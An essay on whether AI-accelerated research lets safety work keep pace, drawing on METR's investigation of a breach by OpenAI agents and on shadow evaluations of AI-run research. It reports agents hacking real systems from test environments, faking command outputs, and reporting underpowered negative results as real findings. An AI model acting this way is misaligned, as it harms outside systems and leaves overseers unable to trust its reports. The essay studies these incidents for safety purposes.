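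METR's report contains similar lessons. Agents on the message board achieved things they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Safety researchers need to know this, but it would also help anyone trying to make a team of agents more productive.

Both kinds of research can also use the same AI tools to search the literature, write code and draft papers. Chan and colleagues list faster safety research among the reasons an intelligence explosion might be less dangerous than they fear. But if the tools helped both kinds equally, safety research would keep its relative position, and everyone would have less time to act on its findings.

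A company can favour safety research by choosing what to publish. An account of an accident, including which tests missed it and which changes prevented a repeat, is probably more useful for safety than a new training method. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Sharing these records would help outsiders more than a quick announcement with few details, and a company could choose to do it without better AI.

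### Duplication in a small field

A small field can still have a lot of duplication, because duplication in the apple-picking model depends on the number of teams per problem. Suppose 20 safety teams choose at random among 100 equally good problems. They will work on about 18 different ones, so about 9 percent of their effort will be duplication. If all 20 choose among the ten problems in the news, they will cover about nine, and more than half of their effort will be duplication. Safety teams may well crowd together like this, because much of their material comes from a few companies' models and a few well-known incidents.

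There is at least one recent case of overlap. Kirgis and his co-authors invented what they call *shadow evaluations*, in which an AI agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. They mention that Ahmed and colleagues were using a similar approach at the same time. One case doesn't show how common overlap is, and this one may have wasted little effort. Grading takes experts days, so Kirgis and his co-authors could study only two papers, and a second group studying different papers would add useful evidence.

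Companies seem to have encountered the same dangers separately. Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, but they said so only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. The companies may have warned each other in private. If they did not, each had to discover for itself that its models could reach real systems from its test environments, which meant damage to other people's systems as well as repeated research. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously suggest that they will share more when they can avoid embarrassment.

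Safety researchers often want repetition, though, because a company has a commercial interest in finding that its own model is safe. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and OpenAI each published a report, and a system designed to eliminate duplication might have cancelled METR's.

The value of the second report depends on how independent it is. METR took no payment and had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. But OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR's researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, some of which they already had, and METR substantially revised its account. The researchers also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some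 of their decisions about the text.

Repeating a judgment can also show how unreliable the first one was. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and his co-authors report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A safety test that depends on similar judgments needs more than one team to run it.

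### Access and computing power

However quickly researchers share results, they have to run a model to find out what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was unreleased, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI says its own researchers could not use it either. That may be a sensible precaution, but it left METR reading records of what the agents had done. The scope of the investigation did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

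Reading the records required a lot of computing power because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days. OpenAI provided it free and raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Few university groups could pay for such an investigation themselves, so most would need the company to agree to provide the AI for free.

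### Trusting safety work that AI produces

AI has already done well on some safety problems. Wen and colleagues, cited by Kirgis et al., had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This setup models a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents improved on the human results they were compared with. A program could score each attempt, so nobody had to judge the ideas.

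The results were much worse when people had to judge them. In the shadow evaluations, each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers clearly rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after testing them on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up.

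The agents also presented negative results from tests that were too small as if they were real findings, a mistake that could be dangerous in safety research. A model that misbehaves about one time in seven would still pass all 20 trials of a test roughly 5 percent of the time. An agent that reported "no sign of deception" after such a test would give false reassurance, and faster communication would spread it to everyone.

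Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that AI can recognise some bad research before it can do good research. But reviewers that reject everything have not shown that they can recognise good work, and safety researchers would need them to do that before relying on a result.

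The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. The agents also used less than half of their AI budget, so better instructions or newer models might improve the results.

METR relied on AI to check more than a thousand transcripts because its researchers could not read them all. They describe the AI agents they used as often unreliable. One automated search for transcripts in which OpenAI's agents had faked the output of their commands found 96 but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. METR searched with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents it was investigating were copies of the same model.

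### Time for institutions to act

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with it. Staff then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real. A faster message would have saved little of that time.

The agency's own disclosures have been slower than OpenAI's. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 71 percent of them at least 50 days after learning of them.

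Some protective measures can speed up along with the threats. Chan and colleagues expect this to be easiest in cybersecurity, where AI can help both find and repair weaknesses. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Laws take even longer. The Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. If the law took effect in June 2027, a year after the breach, companies would have replaced their models four times in that year at the pace in the example, or twelve times if capabilities advanced three times as fast.
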